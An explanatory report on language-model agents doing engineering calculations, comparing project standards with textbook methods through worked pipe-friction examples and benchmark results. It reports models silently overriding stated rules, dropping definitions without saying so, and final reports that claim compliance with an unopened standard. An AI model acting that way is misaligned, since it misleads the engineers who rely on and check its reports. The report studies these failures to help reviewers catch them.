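# Reliability of language-model agents on engineering calculations with specified conventions and missing data

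## What an engineering calculation asks of an agent

An engineering calculation uses known quantities to find a number that people then use to build something, such as the depth of a beam or the pressure a pump must supply. Engineers have long done this work by hand, in spreadsheets and with dedicated software. Some now give parts of it to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

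An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop to complete a task. For example, it may open a file, write a short program, run it, read the output and then choose its next step. The model itself only produces text, so software around it, called the *harness*, runs the tools. The harness also supplies the model's context, which is the text the model has in front of it at a given moment. Some failures come from the harness rather than the model. If the harness never loads the project's documents, for instance, no model can follow them. A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, started afresh.

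### The parts of a calculation

Most calculation sheets from a design office have the same parts. The method is the equation or procedure. The inputs are the values it uses, taken from drawings, suppliers' data sheets, site measurements or printed tables. A *convention* is an agreed choice among valid alternatives, such as a definition, a sign, a unit or a rounding rule. The margin is an allowance the engineer adds for wear, future growth or unknowns. The result is a number with a unit and a sensible precision. The sheet also needs to record each value's *provenance*, meaning whether it was given, assumed or calculated, and by whom or what.

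Conventions are easy to overlook because the arithmetic still works when someone mixes two of them. For example, hydraulics commonly uses two friction factors, and the Darcy factor is by definition four times the Fanning factor. Using a Fanning value in a Darcy equation gives an answer that is a quarter of the correct one.

On a real project, the design basis and the project standard constrain these choices. The *design basis* is the document that records the project's requirements and the data and rules for its calculations. The *project standard* is the set of methods, coefficients, margins and definitions that a project, company or adopted code prescribes. The *textbook method* is the general formula with the usual values, found in teaching and reference books. Engineers use it where no standard applies.

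Two competent engineers can get different answers for identical sites if they follow different drainage manuals. In a made-up example, each must size a drain for a 10-hectare site in a storm of 60 mm of rain per hour. Both use the rational method, Q = C × i × A / 360, where Q is the peak flow in cubic metres per second, i the rainfall in mm/h, A the area in hectares and C the runoff coefficient, roughly the share of the rain that runs off instead of soaking in. The first engineer's city prescribes C = 0.70 for this kind of land, which gives 1.17 m³/s. The second engineer's city prescribes C = 0.80 and adds a 20% margin, which gives 1.60 m³/s. Each answer is correct under its own city's manual and would be wrong under the other's.

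### A pipe as the working example

This example, also constructed for illustration, can be checked with a pocket calculator. Water with a density of 1000 kg/m³ and a viscosity of 0.001 Pa s flows at 2.0 m/s through 200 m of steel pipe with an inside diameter of 100 mm. What is the pressure drop due to friction along the pipe?

The textbook method is the Darcy-Weisbach equation:

Δp = f × (L / D) × (ρV² / 2)

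Here Δp is the pressure drop, L the length of the pipe, D its diameter, ρ the density of the water, V its speed and f the Darcy friction factor. Most of the work is in finding f, which depends on two dimensionless numbers. The Reynolds number, Re = ρVD/μ, where μ is the viscosity, indicates how turbulent the flow is. The relative roughness, ε/D, is the height of the bumps on the pipe wall divided by the diameter.

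For turbulent flow the usual reference is the Colebrook equation, which has f on both sides. An engineer can solve it by iteration or accept an explicit formula that matches it only approximately, the two routes that *Symbolic regression based genetic approximations of the Colebrook equation for flow friction* (2018) sets out. The Swamee-Jain formula of 1976 is one such approximation:

f = 0.25 / [log₁₀( ε/(3.7D) + 5.74/Re^0.9 )]²

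With a textbook roughness for new steel, 0.045 mm, the calculation runs as follows:

- Reynolds number: 1000 × 2.0 × 0.100 / 0.001 = 200,000, well into turbulent flow.
- Relative roughness: 0.045 / 100 = 0.00045.
- Inside the logarithm: 0.0001216 + 0.0000973 = 0.0002189, whose logarithm is −3.660.
- Friction factor: 0.25 / 3.660² = 0.0187.
- Pressure drop: 0.01867 × 2,000 × 2,000 Pa = 74.7 kPa.

Even this answer varies slightly with the formula and rounding. Iterating the Colebrook equation gives a friction factor of 0.01856 and a pressure drop of 74.2 kPa. Rounding the Swamee-Jain factor to 0.0187 before the last step gives 74.8 kPa. These results are too close to tell which is physically more accurate, since Moody, who drew the standard chart of friction factors, put its accuracy at about ±5% for smooth pipes and ±10% for rough ones. A project picks one formula and one rounding rule so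 that its calculations agree with each other and a checker can reproduce them. A project standard may also change the answer much more by prescribing a different roughness or adding a margin.

The roughness is also the value most likely to be absent from the paperwork. A *missing input* is a value that the prescribed method needs but the supplied material does not contain. Suppose the roughness is missing and the agent uses 0.045 mm. If the agent labels the figure as its own choice and gives a reason (new commercial steel, usual handbook value), the figure is a *declared assumption*. If the agent lists "ε = 0.045 mm" among the supplied data, the figure is an *invented value*, meaning one that has no source in the supplied material and is not declared as an assumption. The pressure drop is 74.7 kPa in both cases, and also when the design basis gives 0.045 mm, so a reviewer who looks only at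 the answer cannot tell the three cases apart.

### How well models solve fully specified problems

Current models are good at engineering calculations when the problem states every input. The most recent evidence comes from *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a set of computer-generated engineering problems. Specialists wrote 150 templates across chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, writes the question, and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity. Three experts in the relevant branch all had to approve a template before it was included. The set has 15 versions of each template, for a total of 2,250 questions.

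The latest version of the benchmark covers eleven models released in 2025 and 2026. Each answered every question once, with no tools and no documents to look things up in, so the main scores describe models and not agents. Five of the eleven give the range:

| Model | Average score on final answers | Templates solved in all 15 versions | Correct answers with a flagged arithmetic slip |
|---|---|---|---|
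| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 90% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 87% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 72% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 51% | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 31% | 14.7% |

The middle column is more useful than the average to someone who has to rely on the output. GPT-5.4 mini scores almost 97% overall but misses at least one version of more than a quarter of the templates. The versions differ in their numbers and sometimes in the reasoning they need. Models rarely fail a template completely, and none failed all fifteen versions of more than five templates.

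The last column comes from an automatic check that recomputes the arithmetic a model shows. An expert reviewed 189 of the errors it flagged and confirmed 171 as real, all in solutions whose final answers were marked correct. Three experts also read 137 wrong answers from four models and found mostly calculation errors. Wrong formulas and set-ups were less common on the easy problems than on the harder ones.

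An agent normally has a calculator, which ought to help with arithmetic. In a side experiment on 450 of the EngTrace questions, Gull and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter. Fewer of GPT-5.4 mini's correct answers were flagged for arithmetic errors, but neither model's final-answer score changed by more than 0.05. Claude Sonnet 5 had little room to improve, and both models could choose when to use the tool, so requiring it might have a larger effect. The evidence is limited, but this is the closest EngTrace comes to testing an agent.

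The earlier benchmark *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation. Although the paper was formally published in July 2026, those models are now old, so the results are more informative about where models go wrong than about how good they are now. The models averaged 82.9% on Level 1 problems, which need one step with a known formula, and 66.6% on Level 2 problems, which chain several steps under stated constraints.

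The benchmark also contains rewritten versions of each problem. Changing the wording or the numbers of the Level 2 problems cut the average score to 61.6%. Adding the relevant formulas and constants brought it to 68.6%, and reducing the problems to pure mathematics brought it to 79.2%. A good part of the difficulty therefore lay in getting from a described situation to the right equation. I expect newer models have narrowed that gap, but EngiBench has no scores for them.

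The third set, from *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026), is broader and shallower. It has 57,750 questions with model answers in nine engineering fields, spread evenly over 55 subdomains, seven kinds of task (including calculation, explanation and troubleshooting) and three levels of difficulty. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged above 4.30 out of 5. Those averages mix calculations with definitions and explanations, so they are weak evidence of how well the models calculate.

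### What such tests leave out

One of the sample questions in EngTrace uses the rational method, which the two drainage engineers also used. It gives the rainfall, the area, the formula, the required units, the runoff coefficient and the US drainage manual that the coefficient comes from. The question already specifies everything that made the two engineers differ, leaving only multiplication. Not every question states its formula, but Gull and colleagues describe the whole set as "examination-style by construction", because a program has to be able to compute the answer.

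A test of this kind supplies all the inputs, except perhaps a physical constant, and accepts one answer. It would not normally include a missing roughness value or a company standard that contradicts the handbook. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) similarly criticized earlier evaluations for relying on simplified cases adapted from exams. They drew their own questions from a real glass-foaming plant and a simulated factory, and counted only the worst of several answers to each question, which is sensible where reliability matters. But the four models they tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the questions deal mainly with how a plant behaves and why its designers built it that way, and none asks for a calculation by a prescribed method.

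A benchmark's tolerance also determines whether a convention affects the score. EngiBench allows ±2% on Levels 1 and 2, and for problems that are mainly calculation it accepts a number without a unit. If the pipe problem were an EngiBench question with a reference answer of 74.7 kPa, the Colebrook result of 74.2 kPa would pass. It would fail on EngTrace, which allows about 0.2%, or one unit in the last digit shown if that is wider. The stricter rule does catch some broken conventions. The five best models on EngTrace gave 126 answers that the benchmark marked simply incorrect, and 38 of them were within 0.2% of the target on questions that specified the number of digits. In those cases, the engineering was probably fine and the model had not followed the rounding instruction.

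An error is much harder to catch when a wrong rule happens to produce the right number. Gull and colleagues paired 60 misstated rules with correct answers. Their automatic checks flagged none, and four language models acting as judges marked at most about a third as errors. A project reviewer faces the same difficulty when an agent cites the wrong clause of a standard but still gets a plausible figure.

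EngiBench's third level consists of 43 open-ended problems from mathematical modelling competitions, marked against a scoring guide. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the models on these, with 7.1 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for human experts. Models were weaker at handling uncertainty and applying specialist knowledge than at picking out the relevant information. Answers earn marks for sensible assumptions, but the problems do not test whether a model keeps to assumptions that somebody else has fixed.

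Naser and colleagues come closest to describing the behaviour that matters on a project. They warn that a model can satisfy a user in conversation while failing to point out missing data or introducing untracked assumptions, and that many evaluations treat "produced an answer" as if it meant "produced a usable artifact". Yet their dataset excludes the choice of local codes and compliance with any particular set of regulations because, they argue, such work needs a context and a chain of liability that no benchmark can provide. That is a fair limit for a dataset, but it means that a high ERI score is not evidence that an agent will follow the standard a project has adopted.

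## Choosing between the textbook formula and the project standard

When a project standard specifies the method, an agent only has to find it and apply it, which should be easier than choosing a method from scratch. The agent can still use the textbook formula by mistake, because that formula appears many times in the language model's training data and the project's own rules probably don't appear at all. The resulting calculation can be fluent and free of arithmetic errors even though the method is wrong.

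### The pipe under a project standard

Suppose an invented project standard for friction in steel pipe applies to the pipe from the working example. The standard requires the engineer to use a roughness of 0.15 mm, to allow for years of rust and scale, and to add 20% to the calculated pressure drop. The flow, the dimensions and the Swamee-Jain formula stay the same.

- Relative roughness: 0.15 / 100 = 0.0015.
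- Inside the logarithm: 0.0004054 + 0.0000973 = 0.0005027, whose logarithm is −3.299.
- Friction factor: 0.25 / 3.299² = 0.0230.
- Pressure drop before the margin: 0.02297 × 2,000 × 2,000 Pa = 91.9 kPa.
- Pressure drop after the margin: 91.9 × 1.2 = 110.3 kPa.

The textbook method gave 74.7 kPa, about a third less. A pump chosen on that figure could be too small for the project. The figure comes from a respected formula and a sensible roughness for new steel, so a reviewer who does not have the standard open has no reason to question it.

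Confusing two definitions of the friction factor can cause a larger error than using the textbook roughness, yet be easier to catch. Suppose the standard's chart gives Fanning friction factors. The value for this pipe would be 0.0057, a quarter of the Darcy factor, and an agent that used it in the Darcy-Weisbach equation would get a pressure drop of 23.0 kPa before the margin. A range check on the friction factor would catch this, because even a perfectly smooth pipe has a Darcy factor of about 0.016 at this Reynolds number. The textbook roughness of 0.045 mm would pass any range check because it is a plausible value.

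Several other slips are available, and each has its own answer:

| What the agent does | Friction factor used | Pressure drop reported |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the standard | 0.0230 | 110.3 kPa |
| Follows the textbook throughout | 0.0187 | 74.7 kPa |
| Uses the standard's roughness but omits the margin | 0.0230 | 91.9 kPa |
| Uses the textbook roughness but adds the margin | 0.0187 | 89.6 kPa |
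| Adds the 20% to the flow speed instead of the pressure drop | 0.0228 | 131.3 kPa |
| Uses a Fanning factor as if it were a Darcy factor, then adds the margin | 0.0057 | 27.6 kPa |

### Four ways to end up with the wrong method

Identifying the mistake often requires the record of the run as well as the answer. The record is usually enough if the harness saves the agent's messages and every tool call with its output.

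In the simplest case, the agent never opens the standard. It lists the project folder, perhaps reads the task description, and then starts writing code, so no tool output in the record contains the clause on roughness. The final report may still claim compliance because the task description mentioned the standard by name. The agent can also miss the clause because a read failed or a search returned a different file, but then the fault lies in the harness or the document store, and a better model would not fix it.

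An agent can also read the standard but still use the familiar formula. For example, a tool output shows the clause with 0.15 mm, but the script written some steps later contains 0.000045 m. The agent may have restated the rule correctly in between. Many harnesses save only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, so the reliable way to catch this error is to compare the tool output with the script.

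Using the wrong edition, scope or definition is harder to detect, because every number in the script has a source in the project's documents and a search for unsourced values finds nothing. If a superseded revision of the standard had a 10% margin, an agent that opened that file would report 101.1 kPa and cite a real clause. The reviewer has to check the file's revision number, the kind of pipe the clause covers, and the clause's definition of each symbol. The 131.3 kPa in the table comes from reading "20% margin" as a margin on flow, which is how another standard might well define it.

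Finally, the agent can mix the two methods, using the project's value in one line of the script and the textbook's in another. This seems most likely when the project's rules are in different places, such as when the roughness is in a materials table and the margin is in a general clause forty pages earlier. In the pipe example, the two half-correct answers, 91.9 and 89.6 kPa, differ by only 2.5%, so a reviewer who guesses the mistake from the number could easily correct the wrong line.

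An agent that never opened the standard and an agent that read it but still used the textbook formula would both report 74.7 kPa. Automatically loading the standard into the context would help the first agent but do little for the second, which had already seen the clause and still entered 0.045.

### When a test can tell the methods apart

Anyone who wants to know which method an agent prefers has to set it problems where the choice changes the result by enough. Call the standard's answer S and the textbook's answer T. A typical grader accepts any answer x that lies within a fraction τ of the reference, so that

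|x − S| ≤ τ × |S|

The textbook answer fails this test only if

|T − S| / |S| > τ

For the whole pipe calculation, the two methods give answers that differ by 32%, so any ordinary tolerance will separate them. Changing the roughness rule alone gives a 19% difference (74.7 versus 91.9 kPa), but this would fall to about 5% if the water moved at only 0.1 m/s, because wall roughness would matter far less. Choosing between the Colebrook equation and Swamee-Jain changes the answer by only 0.6%. A problem that tests one clause well can therefore be useless for testing another.

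Agents that use the textbook method will not all get exactly T, because they round at different steps, so the gap between S and T should exceed the tolerance by at least the spread in their answers. To identify the method from the answer, the tester also needs a gap larger than τ × (|S| + |T|), so that the accepted bands around S and T do not overlap. For example, with a 2% band around each candidate answer, a result of 91.0 kPa could come from using the project's roughness without its margin or the textbook's roughness with that margin.

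The tester also needs to know T for the particular model, since one model may give 0.045 mm for steel from memory and another 0.05. *MemToC* (2026), a general benchmark of conflicts between a model's memory and a tool's output, puts each question to the model without the tool before running any conflict conditions. An engineering test could likewise run every problem once without the standard.

A calculation can give a correct number and still break the project's rules. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) points out that reviewers can reject a software patch that passes every test because it breaks the project's design conventions, and that projects seldom write those conventions down. Engineering offices also have unwritten rules, which an agent has no way to read.

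### Experiments on models that override what they are given

No published study appears to have measured how often agents use the prescribed method for an engineering calculation when it differs from the textbook one. The nearest evidence comes from general tests in mathematics, logic and document reading, mostly of models without tools. These tests show that models sometimes fall back on what is familiar instead of following what the task specifies.

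Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They changed a condition in well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one, a pair of rabbits in the Fibonacci puzzle is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model (one trained to write out long working before it answers) interpreted this as temporary infertility and produced the Fibonacci sequence. Another problem stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

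The set has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. To separate misreading from overriding, a second language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judged whether the model had understood the changed condition. The main score counts correct answers only among the attempts that passed this check. Jang and colleagues compared ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts:

| Models compared (ordinary / reasoning) | Altered competition maths (34 problems) | Altered puzzles (80) |
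|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off / on | 46% / 24% | 74% / 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 55% / 49% | 66% / 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off / on | 59% / 50% | 70% / 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 58% / 57% | 80% / 66% |

The maths scores are uncertain by five to eight points either way, so several of those gaps could be noise, but the drop for Qwen3-235B is too large for that. Extra reasoning mostly failed to help and sometimes hurt, the opposite of what one would expect on a calculation benchmark. There were exceptions, such as o3-mini, which beat ChatGPT-4o on the other set of altered maths problems. Qwen3-32B with thinking on solved 75% of the original competition problems and 33% of the altered ones. Some of that fall may be because the altered problems were harder, but that cannot explain why the same model did better on them with thinking off.

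Jang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the reasoning, and a reviewer can look for each in the record of a run. Sometimes the model produces several readings of a clear condition and switches between them. Sometimes it treats the condition as a typo or a translation error. Sometimes it attends to only part of the instructions, usually the latest or most prominent part. In the pipe calculation, these patterns might appear as a long discussion of what "roughness" means, a remark that 0.15 mm must be meant for old pipe, and a report that applies the margin but not the roughness.

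A passing mention of the textbook method is not a concern by itself. Jang and colleagues compared the wording of each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy stayed steady until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the altered one, then dropped sharply.

They also tried two remedies on Qwen3-32B. Telling the model that the problem contained no errors and that it must follow the problem as written raised its score on altered competition problems from 33% to 45%, with the best of three wordings. Cutting the reasoning short raised that score to 54%, but lowered the score on the original problems from 75% to 31%, which would make this remedy unsuitable for an agent that has to do real calculations. All these models date from May 2025 or earlier.

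*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, early 2026) is a smaller test that deals more directly with definitions. It gave 30 short digital-logic prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, without tools. Some prompts redefined a familiar operator or circuit element. For example, one defined AB, which normally means "A and B" in Boolean algebra, as "A or B" and asked for a simplification of AB + A'B, where A' means "not A". Under the new definition the expression is always true, but ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, which is correct under the standard definition. Claude followed the new definition there, but it rejected another prompt's nonstandard definition of a NAND gate and used the usual one.

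Claude and ChatGPT each scored 86% on the redefinition prompts, and Gemini scored 71%. These scores are consistent with seven prompts, of which Claude and ChatGPT each missed one and Gemini missed two. Seven prompts with one recorded answer each are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the paper's tables disagree about some of the other errors, so the individual cases are more informative than the totals. Claude openly rejected the NAND definition, so a reader could see the change and object to it, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini dropped the definition of AB without saying so.

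Real standards are much longer than a one-line redefinition. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on documents averaging about 10,000 tokens (roughly, word pieces) that contained rules the models could not already know. Specialists invented some of the material, including whole legal systems, and created other parts by altering existing definitions and technical specifications. The documents were already in the context, so no model could fail by not opening a file. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, models solved fewer than 1%.

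Those figures are less bad than they sound, because a model had to satisfy every item on a task's marking list, and the average list had 16.6 items. A model that met each item 90% of the time, independently of the others, would fully solve a 16.6-item task about 17% of the time. The results are compatible with models that follow most of the rules most of the time, like the agent that applied the roughness but left out the margin.

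Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored something in the document, and 60% to 66% used something from it incorrectly (many did both). The better models ignored less but misused the material about as often as the weaker ones. If the same pattern holds for engineering standards, stronger models will skip the standard less often, and more of the errors left for a reviewer to find will be wrong scopes and definitions.

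Performance also depended on the type of rule. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying legal and regulatory provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematical systems. An engineering standard contains both kinds of material, and agents may find it easier to look up the right clause than to use a familiar symbol in an unfamiliar sense.

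The documents mostly stated their rules plainly. A follow-up on the same benchmark, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to something in the task or the document, and 71.6% to an explicit statement.

Agents can also drift away from the textbook formula. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) tested models on science problems given either alone or after ten examples that paired observations with answers. The examples made models less likely to recall the governing formula. A project folder full of old calculation sheets might have a similar effect, with the agent copying the pattern of earlier answers instead of applying the current standard. This is a guess based on a test of science questions, but keeping superseded sheets out of the agent's reach takes little effort.

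### What engineering tasks add

In engineering itself, the best evidence that models rely on the textbook comes from EngDesign, a benchmark introduced in *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025). It has 101 design tasks in nine fields, including control systems, structures and signal processing. No task has a single correct answer. A program extracts the model's design, simulates it and checks whether it meets the stated requirements. The best of the twelve models tested, o3, passed 34% of the time. The models date from early 2025 and worked from a prompt, without project documents.

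Guo and colleagues then read the failed designs of three models and labelled what had gone wrong. One label was "prior knowledge overreliance", for a model that applies a memorized pattern or textbook solution without adapting it to the task. It made up 18.8% of the labels for o4-mini, 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the last two models, the full breakdown was:

| Error label | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
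|---|---|---|
| Lacks the necessary engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Violates an explicit constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Relies too much on prior knowledge | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Fabricates equations, parameters or designs | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Calculates incorrectly | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the labels, not of the failed tasks, because a failed design could receive several labels and the columns add up to 100%. They also cover only failed designs, so they leave out any model that ignored the task's particulars and used a stock solution that happened to meet the requirements. The 10% to 19% range therefore measures how often falling back on the textbook appeared among the identified causes of failure, not how often models do it overall. The categories also overlap. An agent that used 0.045 mm on the pipe project would be relying on prior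 knowledge and violating an explicit constraint in the same line of code.

The low share of calculation errors matters for planning a review because, in 2025, the models already failed far more often by choosing the wrong thing to calculate than by getting the arithmetic wrong. Simulator feedback raised o3's pass rate to almost 60% on a subset of 71 tasks after ten rounds of correction. But a simulator helps correct only what it measures. A pipe model that checks whether enough water arrives would not show that the agent had left out the project's 20% margin.

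The most encouraging result comes from *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), which tested an agent on a type of task that engineers do at GKN Aerospace in Sweden, where the lead author works. The company makes a structure for the rear of a jet engine, and the engine manufacturer periodically sends new loads for it. An engineer has to process those loads by a documented company procedure before running a strength analysis. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, could read the procedure from a document server. It could also read the instructions for a company-maintained Python tool, which did the load calculations.

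The new delivery differed from the previous one in four ways:

- The file was in YAML format instead of JSON, which the existing tool could not read.
- The loads were in imperial units instead of SI.
- The attachment points had the names "right" and "left" instead of "starboard" and "port".
- The engine manufacturer required a factor of 1.04 on all forces in the x direction.

A conventional script would stop at the new file format, and the new names would make the later analysis fail. The units and the factor are more dangerous because a script that did not account for them would run to the end and output wrong loads.

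The agent found all four changes while reading, before it wrote any code. It put them into a seven-step plan, and the first engineer approved the plan and left the agent to carry it out. A second engineer, who had not worked this way before, asked for one step at a time and inspected every intermediate result. Both sessions produced the same load files. The agent also passed all of its repeated runs, which a later section discusses.

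The evaluation checked both the method and the final loads. A language model examined each script to see whether it handled all four changes, and a domain expert reviewed those judgements and agreed with every one. A separate program compared the loads with an expert-approved reference. Checking the loads alone can miss an omission if the tolerance is too wide. An agent that forgot the 1.04 factor would report x forces 3.8% too low, and a grader with a ±5% tolerance would accept them.

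DUCTILE is good evidence that an agent from early 2026 can follow a written procedure and handle changes in units, names and method. It is weaker evidence that an agent will follow a project standard that conflicts with the textbook. The 1.04 factor was in the task description and no handbook gives a competing value, so the agent only had to notice the instruction and carry it out. An agent on the pipe project has to set aside a number it recalls. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues give an example of such a conflict, a titanium alloy whose yield strength a model recalls as 880 MPa when a materials database gives 620 MPa at the required 400 °C, but they did not measure how often this happens.

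While preparing the case, the researchers also had to add steps that experienced engineers knew but the procedure left out. An office that gives its agent a procedure without such additions should expect somewhat worse results.

### When the standard is silent, outdated or unsafe

In the cases so far, the standard has been right and the textbook wrong. But sometimes the standard has no rule for the calculation, names an obsolete method, or contains a mistake. An agent that follows such a standard without comment also causes harm.

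The easiest case to handle is one that the project standard doesn't cover. If the standard covers steel pipe and the drawing specifies plastic, no clause applies, and it would be wrong to apply the steel roughness outside the standard's scope. The agent can reasonably use the textbook method as long as it reports that choice and says what the standard leaves out. A case study in *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an open-source platform for chemical engineering agents, gives an example. The intended method for predicting how some mixtures behave could not run, so the agents substituted the Peng-Robinson equation, a standard textbook model, and recorded the decision. The platform later reported that those mixtures lay outside the range in which the method had been benchmarked. One can ask little more of the software, but the substitute numbers were still in the project files, and a person had to act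 on the warning.

When a project's standard is outdated, the agent should still calculate with the edition the project has adopted and report that a newer one exists. Contracts and permits often fix an edition on purpose. An agent that switches to the latest edition without saying so makes the same mistake as one that silently reverts to the textbook formula, even if the newer method is technically better.

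The choice is hardest when the standard itself looks wrong. Suppose a misprint gives the roughness as 1.5 mm instead of 0.15 mm. Following the standard literally gives 211.5 kPa, while an agent that silently corrects the misprint reports 110.3 kPa, the result the standard's editors intended. But the same behaviour produced a Fibonacci sequence for infertile rabbits, and the agent cannot tell on its own whether it is correcting a misprint or overriding a deliberate instruction. Jang and colleagues concede that suspecting an error in an odd instruction is not wrong in itself. The suspicion is useful if the agent reports it instead of silently acting on it. The agent should calculate both the result the standard literally requires and the alternative, and show them to the engineer with the clause in question. If the work cannot continue without a choice, the agent should stop.

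Telling the agent to pick the safer number does not solve this problem, because the agent can't tell which number is safer without knowing what it will be used for. The higher pressure drop is the cautious choice for sizing a pump, but it is unsafe for checking the maximum pressure on equipment further along the pipe, because more friction means less pressure downstream.

The decision therefore belongs to the engineer responsible for the calculation, or to whoever has authority to approve a departure from the standard. Software can do part of the checking. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) uses a structural solver and an automatic code checker that the language model cannot influence. This is a good way to determine whether a beam satisfies the rules in the checker, but it cannot determine whether those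 rules are right for the beam.

The instructions in the harness should reflect the same division of authority. One prompt tested in MemToC instructs the model to use its own knowledge instead of a tool's output whenever the two conflict and it is confident. That is a legitimate instruction to study, but it would be a bad rule on an engineering project, because the model is most confident about the textbook formula.

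An agent that correctly refuses an unsafe instruction may still omit a required step. In one CL-bench task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and demanded a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro identified that the manual contained no such function and declined to use it, but its alternative plan omitted the airspace request that the manual required.

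## Giving the agent the project standard: documents, instructions and retrieval

An agent can apply the pipe standard only if it has the 0.15 mm roughness and the 20% margin. An office has four common ways to supply them. Someone can paste the clause into the prompt, the text that starts the run. The office can keep its standards in a document store that the agent searches. It can write a *skill*, a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a type of task. Or it can turn the rule into a script that takes the pipe's dimensions from the agent and does the calculation with the required roughness and margin.

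With any of these, the agent or its harness has to find the rule, open it, judge correctly whether it applies to this pipe, and then follow it. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 81% of the time. The routes tend to break at different steps:

| Route | Finding the rule | Opening it | Judging whether it applies | Following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
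| Text in the prompt | A person does this, and may paste an old revision | Automatic | Hard if the clause arrives without its scope | The model can fall back on the textbook value |
| Document store | The search can miss the clause or rank a handbook above it | The agent may read one passage and not the definitions it relies on | The agent often has only a fragment to go on | The model can fall back on the textbook value |
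| Skill | Depends on a one-line description | The model may never load it | Depends on how clearly the skill states its limits | Examples in the skill can displace the project's own values |
| Script | The agent may not know it exists | The agent may write its own code instead | The script can check part of the scope | The code fixes the method, but not the inputs |

### Text in the prompt

Short rules work well in the prompt because the agent doesn't have to look for them. For example, the pipe standard's two numbers and the definition of its margin fit in a few lines. Many harnesses also load an instruction file at the start of every session, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code or AGENTS.md in Codex. This file is a good place to record which standard and revision govern the project, and where to find them.

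The best evidence for spelling out requirements in the prompt comes from building engineering. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, collected eight jobs that engineers had already completed, such as calibrating a thermal model of a building. They kept three versions of each job:

- the engineer's original request;
- a structured request, written after a language model had questioned the engineer about the inputs, the deliverables, the scoring and four other matters;
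- the structured request plus the engineer's own advice on how to do the work.

Six models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol) attempted each version at three levels of reasoning effort, for 18 runs per version. The researchers first tried a marking program on the engineer's own result, then used it to mark each run out of 100.

On the seven jobs with a separate original request, the structured request raised the mean score from 27 to 75 and the success rate from 5% to 76%. In most of the failures on original requests, the agent had done reasonable work but delivered it in a form that the program couldn't check, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones, so most of the gain didn't come from better engineering. Nine runs retrieved the correct weather data but failed because they left out columns of coordinates that nobody had asked for. An undefined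 "20% margin" is the same kind of gap, because the agent hasn't been told which convention to follow. Filling the gaps took the engineers a median of 65 minutes per job.

Pasting in the whole standard is a less reliable fix. The models in CL-bench had every document in context from the start but still ignored or misused parts of them.

### A searchable document store

A long standard, or a set of several, usually goes into a document store. The software typically splits each document into passages and returns the ones that best match the agent's query. A search for "steel pipe roughness" may therefore return the table with 0.15 mm but not the general clause on margins, because that clause mentions neither steel nor roughness. The agent then sees only part of the rule, even though it found the right document.

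Keeping different kinds of document in one store adds a further risk. The design agent in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) draws on a single knowledge base of handbooks, engineering standards and past designs, which is reasonable for generating design concepts. In a pipe calculation, the same arrangement could return the handbook's roughness of 0.045 mm alongside the standard's 0.15 mm, and a close match to the query doesn't show that a value governs the project. Labelling every passage with its document's title, revision and rank would help, as would keeping handbooks in a separate store.

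Agents can use the right passage when they have it. *EngiAI* (Molinari, Felten and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of engineering design tests, one of which isolates how much retrieval contributes to choosing parameters. It reports that four models scored about 1.0 with retrieval and close to zero without it, and treats this mainly as confirmation that the test works. The result doesn't show what happens when a model has learned a different value in training, because a score near zero could mean that the models produced no value, that they produced wrong ones, or that the scoring gave no credit without the document.

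In EngiAI, agents had the most trouble with prompts that contained a condition, completing only 20% to 53% of such tasks on one of the two design problems. Standards also contain many conditions, such as a roughness that depends on the age or lining of the pipe, so an agent that finds the right table may still read the wrong row.

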